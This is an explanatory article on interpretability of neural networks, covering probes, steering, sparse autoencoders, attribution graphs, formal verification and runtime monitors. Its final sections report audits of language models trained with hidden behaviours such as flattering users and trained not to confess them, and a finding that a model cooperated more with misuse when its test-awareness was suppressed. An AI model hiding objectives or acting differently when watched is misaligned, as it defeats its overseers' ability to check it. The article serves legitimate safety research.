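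Detection and steering need not use the same direction. Beaglehole and colleagues describe two groups of points that a line easily separates, but moving a point from one group to its matching place in the other requires a different direction from the one that distinguishes the groups. They find it surprising that a vector that distinguishes English from Chinese can also make a model translate between them, and they leave the explanation open. *Caught and Corrected*, a personal blog post by Glover, reports a mismatch for deception: a probe could read the signal in 17–60 layers, but changing it affected the model's behaviour in only 3–9. These figures need independent confirmation, but the pattern is what one would expect if many layers carry information that only a few use.

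Steering can also change more than the named concept. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on two language models and found that some combinations of method, model and target behaviour severely affected other behaviours. For instance, if steering towards honesty also makes a model more cautious, the added caution could explain a drop in false answers.

A steered model's output can reflect both the added vector and the model's reaction to it, and that reaction may not occur in ordinary use. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* describes models that go off topic under steering and then correct themselves. Suppressing a set of internal features linked to self-correction reduced it by 27%, so most of the mechanism remains unexplained.

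Swapping values between two prompts, one with the concept and one without, tests more closely how the network ordinarily uses the concept. The experimenter measures how far each prompt's activations extend along the concept vector, then gives the second prompt the first one's value and leaves every other direction unchanged. In the extended four-unit network, swapping h₅ or h₄ doesn't change the output, because h₅ is zero for every input and the output doesn't depend on h₄. Swapping the value along the direction for agreement between x₂ and x₃ changes the output by 2, which is exactly how much agreement changes f.

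Even this swap can produce unfamiliar activations. When x₂ and x₃ agree, one of h₂ and h₃ is 2 and the other is 0, but the swap sets both to 1. The output is still correct here because it depends only on their sum, but a language model's later layers might treat the two cases differently. A swap that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may encode the concept in another direction or recompute it in a later layer. Swapping in several layers at once, and comparing the results with swaps along random directions, reduces the risk of being misled by either problem.

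## Decomposing activations without labels

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already named and illustrated with examples. It will miss a feature that a language model relies on but nobody has thought of, such as a turn of phrase that tends to appear in complaints. Researchers therefore also search activations for recurring patterns without using labels, then try to name the patterns.

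Many of a neural network's individual units, usually called neurons, respond to things that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the researchers who first tried to explain that network neuron by neuron.

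The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two activations, which can be positive or negative, and three concepts that rarely occur together. The network could represent the concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first activation changes with all three concepts, so it looks polysemantic, although each direction represents only one concept.

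A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a two-neuron layer represents only two concepts, as the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a language model with a single layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. For a list of activations x, their autoencoder computes

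fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

The first line gives the strength of entry i. The second adds up the entries' directions dᵢ in those strengths, plus a constant c, to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations. Training adjusts e, b, c and d to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that favours using few entries. Because the penalty is multiplied by the length of dᵢ, the autoencoder cannot reduce it just by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long.

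In the example with three concepts, suppose that eᵢ and dᵢ both equal the i-th concept's direction and the constants are zero. For the activations (1, 0), the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only the first entry is active and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two concepts occur together, their directions add up to activations of (0.5, 0.87). Both entries then have a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, and the reconstruction is half as large as it should be. The method works best when few concepts are present at once.

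The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. If a concept has strength s and no other entry interferes, the loss is lowest when the entry's strength is s − λ/2. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to underestimate the strength of every concept and to leave out any concept weaker than λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 after rescaling the activations, so the cut-off for an isolated concept would be 2.5 in the rescaled units.

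They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The table shows how many entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Never active | Entries remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

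On average, fewer than 300 dictionary entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Larger dictionaries contained entries for rarer concepts, and some entries that appeared dead may have represented something that occurs less than once in 10 million tokens.

### How an entry gets its label

A trained dictionary is a list of directions without names. To label an entry, researchers look for what the texts that activate it have in common:

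1. Run a large collection of text through the language model and the autoencoder, and record the entry's strength on every token.
2. Read the texts where the entry is strongest, along with a random sample of texts where it is active.
3. Propose a description that fits them.
4. Check the description against other texts that activate the entry.

For the last step, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each description fit the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Their examples include entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transport infrastructure. These entries also responded to relevant images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to describe, and state that the examples do not represent the whole dictionary.

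The ratings test whether the concept is present when the entry is active, but not whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present. An entry that responded to tourists' descriptions of the bridge and ignored engineering reports could get a perfect score. Reading only the strongest examples can make a label look more precise than it is. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, closer inspection showed that an entry labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection.

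Templeton and colleagues also found entries related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, but they warn against reading too much into this. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. For example, a model needs some representation of deception to summarise a novel about a fraudster. Templeton and colleagues also say they have no rigorous way to measure whether the entries faithfully capture the model's computations.

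### Tracing a feature to the input and the output

To explain a prediction, an analyst who has correctly labeled an internal feature still has to find out which parts of the input activated it and whether it affected the output.

The agreement feature in the four-unit network, h₂ + h₃, is a simple example. When all four inputs are 1, it equals 2. Flipping either x₂ or x₃ lowers it to 0, while flipping x₁ or x₄ has no effect, so the feature depends on x₂ and x₃. Setting the feature to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the prediction also depends on the feature. The unit h₄ can be traced back to x₄ just as easily, but not forward to any effect on the output.

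In a language model, a feature can be active on one token because of earlier tokens, which is easy to overlook. A sarcasm feature, for example, might be active on a full stop because of words several lines above. Any method for attributing an output to inputs can help find those words, using the feature's activation strength as the output. For instance, an analyst can replace one word at a time and record how much the activation strength changes.

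Templeton and colleagues tested the effect on the output by changing the strength of selected entries, and found that the model's behaviour changed in ways that fit the labels. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when Anthropic boosted the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge no matter how irrelevant it was. As with steering along a concept vector, a large artificial boost does not show what the feature does at its normal strength.

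### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the internal features active on them and the candidates for the next token. The score on each link measures one node's direct contribution to another.

Computing these scores in the original network is difficult because a feature's effect passes through many nonlinear units. Anthropic's researchers therefore replace part of each layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts that part's output instead of reconstructing its input. They also fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, at its values for the prompt. The features' contributions to one another then add linearly. Error nodes represent what the transcoders get wrong, so large contributions from these nodes mean that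 much of the computation remains unexplained.

The four-unit network is simple enough to graph this way without a transcoder. When all four inputs are 1, x₂ and x₃ each contribute 1 to the agreement feature, which contributes 2 to the output. The unit h₁ contributes 4, and h₄ is left out of the graph because it contributes nothing. The contributions add up to 6, and subtracting the constant 3 gives the output of 3.

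This graph is correct for this input but misleading about others. From the graph, a reader would expect flipping both x₂ and x₃ to lower the agreement feature by 4, but the feature stays at 2 because the inputs still agree. If x₃ alone is −1, the agreement feature is zero and disappears from the graph, even though the output is lower because that feature is absent. A graph of one prompt cannot establish a general rule, so an analyst has to compare graphs for several related prompts.

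In the best-known result, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". TIME reports that Anthropic's researchers expected the model to find a rhyming word only at the end of the second line, but they found from its internal features that it had represented "rabbit" by the line break. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, explains in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that such findings can be checked by turning off the relevant part of the model and seeing whether the behaviour stops. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the intervention changed the original model.

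### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, whether or not they affect the output. In the four-unit network, with all inputs at 1, the hidden activations are (1, 2, 0, 1). Multiplying each by its weight in the output gives contributions of (4, 2, 0, 0). Because h₄ is active but contributes nothing, a dictionary for the activations would need to represent it, while one for the contributions could ignore it.

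In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) present CODEC, a method that applies a sparse autoencoder to contributions. They tested it on ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, with 50,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they used integrated gradients to measure how much each channel (one filter applied across the whole image) contributed to the score of the network's top-ranked class. They then trained an autoencoder to express these contributions as combinations of modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

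At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. Some very active channels lowered the score of the chosen class, an effect that could not be identified from their activations alone. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions in the image also tended to have large negative ones at others, but this tendency weakened in later layers.

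Contribution modes corresponded to ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle of the network. This comparison favours contributions, because the contributions for each image were to the network's predicted class, which is usually correct. The autoencoder's input therefore already contained information about the class, although Melander and colleagues emphasise that the autoencoder had no access to class labels.

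Interventions provide more convincing evidence. Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the channels, chosen using the two modes most closely associated with the class "black widow". Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the top channels, the network could accurately classify only black widows. When they repeated the comparison with other classes, they could eliminate a class by removing fewer channels if they chose them using contribution modes instead of activation modes.

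The basic version does not allow negative modes or strengths. This is hard to reconcile with its purpose, because a reconstruction then cannot represent a channel that lowers the score overall. Melander and colleagues report that allowing negative values in the modes made little difference to reconstruction quality.

### Comparisons with random networks and probes

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, how few entries it uses and how easily people or language models can describe the entries. In experiments published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights got nearly the same scores on common quality measures as autoencoders trained on real language models.

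One possible reason is that the text itself has the structure that the autoencoder is trained to find. Any given word is absent from most positions in a text, and a network with random weights still gives different words different activations. An autoencoder could learn an entry that responds only to "bridge", and that entry could get a perfect rating even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

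Some entries from trained models did clearly reflect learned computation, so the finding discredits the scores more than the entries. Entries that respond to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, as some in Claude 3 Sonnet did, are harder to explain without learning, because nothing in random weights would make a network respond alike to "bridge" and its French translation.

Another test is whether the entries are useful. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that plain linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than sparse autoencoders did. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar pattern in attempts at lie detection, and reports that different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model. Probes have the advantage of learning from labels and using all the activations, including the parts that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

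Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these comparisons use concepts someone has already named, for which a probe is the natural tool. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is meant to suggest concepts nobody has labelled. An analyst who finds an unexpected entry can then train a probe for that concept. Researchers could test this argument by planting an unusual feature in a model and checking whether analysts with a dictionary find it more often than analysts without one.

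The interpretability company Goodfire thinks the method needs a different kind of dictionary. It argues that networks often represent concepts as curved shapes, while sparse autoencoders and transcoders can find only straight lines. If a model arranged the months around a circle, for example, an autoencoder might produce a separate entry for each stretch of the circle without showing that the entries belong together. Goodfire still says the straight-line assumption has gotten sparse autoencoders "quite far".

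Sparse autoencoders are still in use despite the negative results. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internal features, lists them for recent open models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. It also lists AxBench, a steering benchmark on which, according to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

### Whether neurons already have one main meaning

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable, which would reduce the need for a dictionary. He published the essay on 15 October 2026 as an informal working hypothesis. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as an example of polysemanticity.

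Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. Showing the network plain V shapes, and cats with the V shape altered, would help show how much of the neuron's response the shape explains.

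He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that has learned one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In superposition, by contrast, a network would group unrelated things because they rarely interfere with each other.

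Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's architecture for its hard-to-interpret neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he judged 99–100% of them to be so after retraining it with later architectural improvements. The networks remained broadly understandable across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in smaller ones represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car. This is evidence that a shortage of neurons does not inevitably produce arbitrary mixtures. But earlier research with probes found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models, so results from image networks do not settle the question for language models.

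### The percentages and what they count

In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its inputs (*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, 2026), so its activation can be positive or negative. Each sign is called a pole. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood.

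Counting poles can give a higher figure than counting neurons. If a neuron responded to medicine when positive and to football when negative, both its poles would count as having one job. If each neuron's two poles were independent, a rate of 90% of poles would mean that only 81% of neurons had one main job on each side, and those two jobs could be unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on judgements about the threshold for ignoring weak activations and about what counts as one thing. Based on small samples, he reports a figure closer to 97% for strong activations that are not arbitrary mixtures, and he recommends treating any single number as a rough guide.

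He also examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the same model. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But both the tools and the standard for success changed between the two studies. The 1.7% and 90% figures are even less comparable because they also come from different models. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against treating the jump between them as a like-for-like improvement.

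Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he considers the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". With a loose enough definition, an ingenious analyst can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, which it explains as all coming from Italy. Even a label that sounds this convincing would need to predict the neuron's response to other Italian products, and to the same products from elsewhere.

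Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron do share a hidden theme. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded text in web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". By contrast, *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that separates a neuron's responses into distinct meanings. It might split one neuron into a cluster for causation and another for prepositions. The dispute over definitions is about whether those are two meanings or two branches of one, and counting clusters cannot resolve it.

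### Whether the labels are complete

Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports his concern that a neuron for pointed objects might have a dangerous role in combination with an apparently unrelated neuron, such as one for socks. Labelling neurons separately would miss this, just as measuring x₂ alone misses its effect on the product x₂·x₃.

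The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that some OpenAI employees praised the essay as a historic advance, at a time when the company had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

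In November 2026, Curt Tigges of Goodfire and colleagues published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the companion's test of how many neurons a model needs. The test keeps the most active neurons for each token, sets the rest to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised parts called experts. Keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.

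That figure left out a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that including it raises the share to about 18% of active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family without separate experts.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
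|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. The number needed for each token still rises because larger models have so many more neurons. These results concern how many neurons matter, not whether each has one meaning, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

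The numbers make Nanda's concern about completeness more concrete. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B are not understood. If the same were true of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons would be unexplained for each token.

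## From identified features to a claim of safe behaviour

Even a complete and correct list of features, which Nanda doubts anyone has, would describe only what a network relied on for the inputs that someone examined. A safety claim covers every input in a stated range, so a single counterexample refutes it, even one that nobody has examined.

Two functions can have the same AGOP but different outputs. In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃, where each input is +1 or −1. Changing one sign gives q = 2x₁ − x₂·x₃, whose gradient is (2, −x₃, −x₂, 0). The minus signs don't change the AGOP, which has the diagonal (4, 1, 1, 0) and zeros elsewhere for both functions.

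Suppose a safety rule forbids any output above 2 when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. If x₁ is also 1, f outputs 3 and breaks the rule. But q never outputs more than 1 when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The two functions rely on the same inputs to the same degree, but only q always follows the rule.

Attributions for single predictions would distinguish f from q, because at (1, 1, 1) gradient times input gives x₂ a score of 1 for f and −1 for q. But some dangers don't affect the output or gradient at any sampled input. Suppose q has an extra term, 10·ReLU(x₄ − 2). In the data, x₄ is always −1 or 1, so the term and its slope are both zero. Adding the term therefore doesn't change the AGOP, integrated gradients between any two examples, or the effect of replacing x₄ with another value from the data. Yet at x₄ = 3 the term adds 10, which raises the output at (1, 1, 1, 3) from 1 to 11.

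Weight decay would tend to shrink a term like this, but the term could survive if the training data included a few cases with x₄ = 3 that the analyst's sample lacks, or if someone added it deliberately. An analyst could find the term in a network this small by reading the weights, but in a large network almost every input has some path of nonzero weights to the output, so finding one is not informative.

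### Calculating a bound for every input

One way to close the gap is to calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each input with its lowest and highest possible values and carrying both through the calculation. The table shows this calculation for q with the extra term, where x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₁ is anywhere between −1 and 1.

| Part of the calculation | x₄ between −1 and 1 | x₄ between −1 and 3 |
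|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| −x₂·x₃ | −1 | −1 |
| x₄ − 2 | −3 to −1 | −3 to 1 |
| 10·ReLU(x₄ − 2) | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| Output | −3 to 1 | −3 to 11 |

For the narrower range, the calculation proves that the output never exceeds 1, so the rule holds for every input in that range without testing them. For the wider range, it reveals a problem that did not appear in the sampled inputs. Because the function is safe only in the narrower range, a safety claim is incomplete unless it states the range it covers.

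Interval arithmetic can also raise false alarms. In the four-unit network that matches f, with every input between −1 and 1, the term 4h₁ is at most 4, and h₂ and h₃ are each at most 2. Adding these limits and subtracting the constant 3 gives an upper bound of 5, but the network's true maximum is 3. The bound is too high because h₂ is positive only when x₂ + x₃ is positive, and h₃ only when that sum is negative, so they can't both be 2 at once. Calculating the bound separately for positive and negative sums gives the true maximum of 3.

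Splitting the problem like this takes much more computation as the network grows, because each ReLU unit can be active or inactive. A network with 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Verification programs avoid checking most of them one by one, but *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Current programs work only on networks far smaller than a modern language model.

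Safe behaviour is also hard to write down as a rule. A rule such as "the output is never above 2" is easy to check, but nobody has a formula for "never deceives the user" that a program could evaluate on a model's output.

### How much testing would be enough

Testing can't prove that failures are impossible, but it can limit how common they are. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

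p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and 3,000 trials with a rate of up to 0.1%. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the target for large passenger aircraft is far stricter, at no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The world's airlines make about forty million flights a year. If these averaged two hours, the whole fleet would need about 37 years, and testing would have to start again if the network were retrained.

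Aviation regulators do not rely on testing in this way, because the software standard DO-178C states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Valentin and colleagues credit the industry's safety record to engineers who specify and understand every step of a component, and then combine design reviews, testing and formal analysis. Engineers train neural networks without this specification, so Valentin and colleagues look to internal features for a substitute.

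The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A billion tests with x₄ at +1 or −1 would give a bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, but they would not show what happens at x₄ = 3. The problem is harder for a language model if it can recognise a test and behave differently in one.

### A landing system that rejects images with too few relevant features

The landing network of Valentin and colleagues finds four reference points on a runway in a photograph taken during the approach. Other software uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position. The camera may be kilometres from the runway, so an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

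In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Methods already exist for the first two. To monitor the representation, Valentin and colleagues apply dictionary learning to a vision transformer, which divides each image into 256 patches and computes 384 activations per patch. They describe each patch using at most eight of the 512 entries in their dictionary.

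They label the entries automatically, using images from a flight simulator and three satellite or mapping services. An entry that is active about equally often in all four sources counts as "contentful", on the assumption that it represents runway structure. One that is active mainly in some sources counts as "stylistic". The dividing line is the median, so half the entries are contentful by definition. In the examples they show, the most active patches fit the labels, with runway markings and edges for contentful entries and rendering artefacts for stylistic ones.

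Valentin and colleagues then estimate how much the output relies on each entry by multiplying the entry's average strength by the size of the final layer's response to its direction. Contentful entries account for 82% of the total in the main network and 80% in a network trained from random weights, a difference well within the error margins. But the main network's median error was 1.9 pixels, and the other network's was 3.2. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a more accurate network from a less accurate one.

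A high reliance score also does not guarantee that an entry affects the output. The final layer scores every patch, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the patch positions. Adding the same amount to every patch's score leaves the weights unchanged, so an entry that is equally strong in all patches could get a high reliance score without moving the predicted points. Contentful entries may also score higher just because they are active more often. Repeating the calculation with a random final layer would show how much of the 82% comes from this, and removing entries one at a time would measure their effects directly. Valentin and colleagues leave removal experiments for future work.

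A runtime monitor also uses the dictionary, and rejects a prediction if too few relevant entries are active. It rejects by default, and each active entry can only raise the probability of acceptance. Using 34 of the 512 entries, of which 78% were contentful, it separated images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a random image with a runway had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random image without one.

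This is a good result for such a simple monitor, but the task was artificial. The negative examples were crops of the same photographs with all four runway corners outside the frame. The monitor is meant to catch cases where the input looks normal but the network still misses what it needs. A closer test would measure whether low scores predict large errors on images that contain the runway. The network makes such errors, since its mean error of 4.4 pixels is more than twice the median.

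Valentin and colleagues also exclude from the feature dictionary the small coloured block that indicates which runway the network should use. They paint this block in the top left corner because about 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways. If the network ignored the block and chose the wrong runway, the entries for markings and edges would probably still be active, and the monitor would accept the prediction.

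A monitor can help a system meet a demanding target because a dangerous error goes undetected only if the network and the monitor both fail. If a network made a dangerous error once in 100,000 landings and its monitor failed once in 10,000, undetected errors would occur once in a billion landings, provided the two failed independently. But the landing monitor uses the activations of the network it is checking, so an image that causes one to fail may well cause both to fail.

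### A robot whose final decisions come from a small network

Corsi and colleagues limit what a large network can do so that they do not need to interpret it. Their design, FEARL, divides a robot's control system into two parts. A large controller reduces images and instructions to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module takes this list and readings from simple sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the action. The safety module has only two layers of 32 units, which makes it small enough for a verification program to analyse.

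The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings. One rule might be that the module must not choose "forward" if an obstacle is close ahead. The program checks the rule for every possible list of numbers from the controller, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the numbers mean or whether they represent the scene correctly. It treats the controller's output like x₄ in the running example, checking the whole range rather than only typical values.

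The program divides the module's inputs into a certified region and a remainder. For inputs in the remainder, a separate check called a shield examines each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. The table shows the simulation results as percentages. One indoor version uses a custom controller, and the other uses SmolVLA, an existing model for controlling robots.

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
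|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 80.1 | 68.2 |
| Outdoor | 82.7 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 |

The shield eliminated violations in every task. Corsi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as small, which is fair for three of the tasks, but the SmolVLA version lost almost 12 points.

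"Certified" means something weaker here than in the interval calculation. The target is that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. How often the robot encounters that 0.5% depends on where it spends its time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the violation rate is at most the product of 0.5%, the certified share, and the highest density of the robot's visits to any part of the input space. For the custom indoor controller, the bound is about 0.4% of steps if visits are spread evenly. If the robot visits one part 50 times as densely, the bound rises to about 20%, which is a weak guarantee.

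In a test, a physical robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield and a 27.8% collision rate without it, which corresponds to five in 18. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the shield helped, but 18 episodes without a collision are, alone, compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

The guarantee also covers only what the sensors read. The indoor robot's distance sensor has 11 rays spread over 180 degrees, which leaves gaps of about 30 centimetres at a distance of one metre, so it can miss a table leg. Corsi and colleagues state that the sensors must be properly calibrated. They also acknowledge that these rules cannot cover some dangers, such as putting a glass too close to the edge of a table, because only the large controller has the understanding needed to recognise them.

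### Audits of models with planted behaviour

A language model has no small set of sensor readings that could define safe behaviour, so researchers have tried searching the model itself for problems. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an audit game in which one team trained a model to have a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the result as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data.

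That comparison shows that more access helped, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of internal features, because the teams differed in their access to data as well as in their tools. The game also involved a single, deliberately planted objective, so finding it shows that an audit can succeed but doesn't measure how often one would.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They taught each version its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained it not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

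The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to each model and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right. The table shows the average success rate over all the models.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
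| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used only the model's text. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Tools that used internal activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training, tools that had helped with easier targets often made the agent less successful.

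The weak results for internal tools may be partly due to the agent using them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise, or failed to turn into the right guess. A more capable agent might benefit more from these tools. The comparison also did not include probes trained to detect a specific behaviour.

For a safety claim, the more serious limitation is that every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour. The agent always made ten guesses and could not conclude that a model was clean, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. They do allow a rough estimate of how much an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects 58% of these models and never flags a clean one. If the audit finds nothing,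 the probability falls from 10% to about 4.5%. This is useful evidence, but far from enough to rule out a hidden behaviour.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic has included evidence from internal features in several of its 2026 cards. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it used sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability*, a secondary summary, reports that in April the researchers studying Claude Mythos Preview used gradients to pick out the autoencoder features that mattered most, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

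Behavioural tests depend on the assumption that the model acts the same way when it isn't being tested. To test this assumption in Opus 4.6, researchers suppressed internal representations associated with being in a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while other test results changed little (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*).
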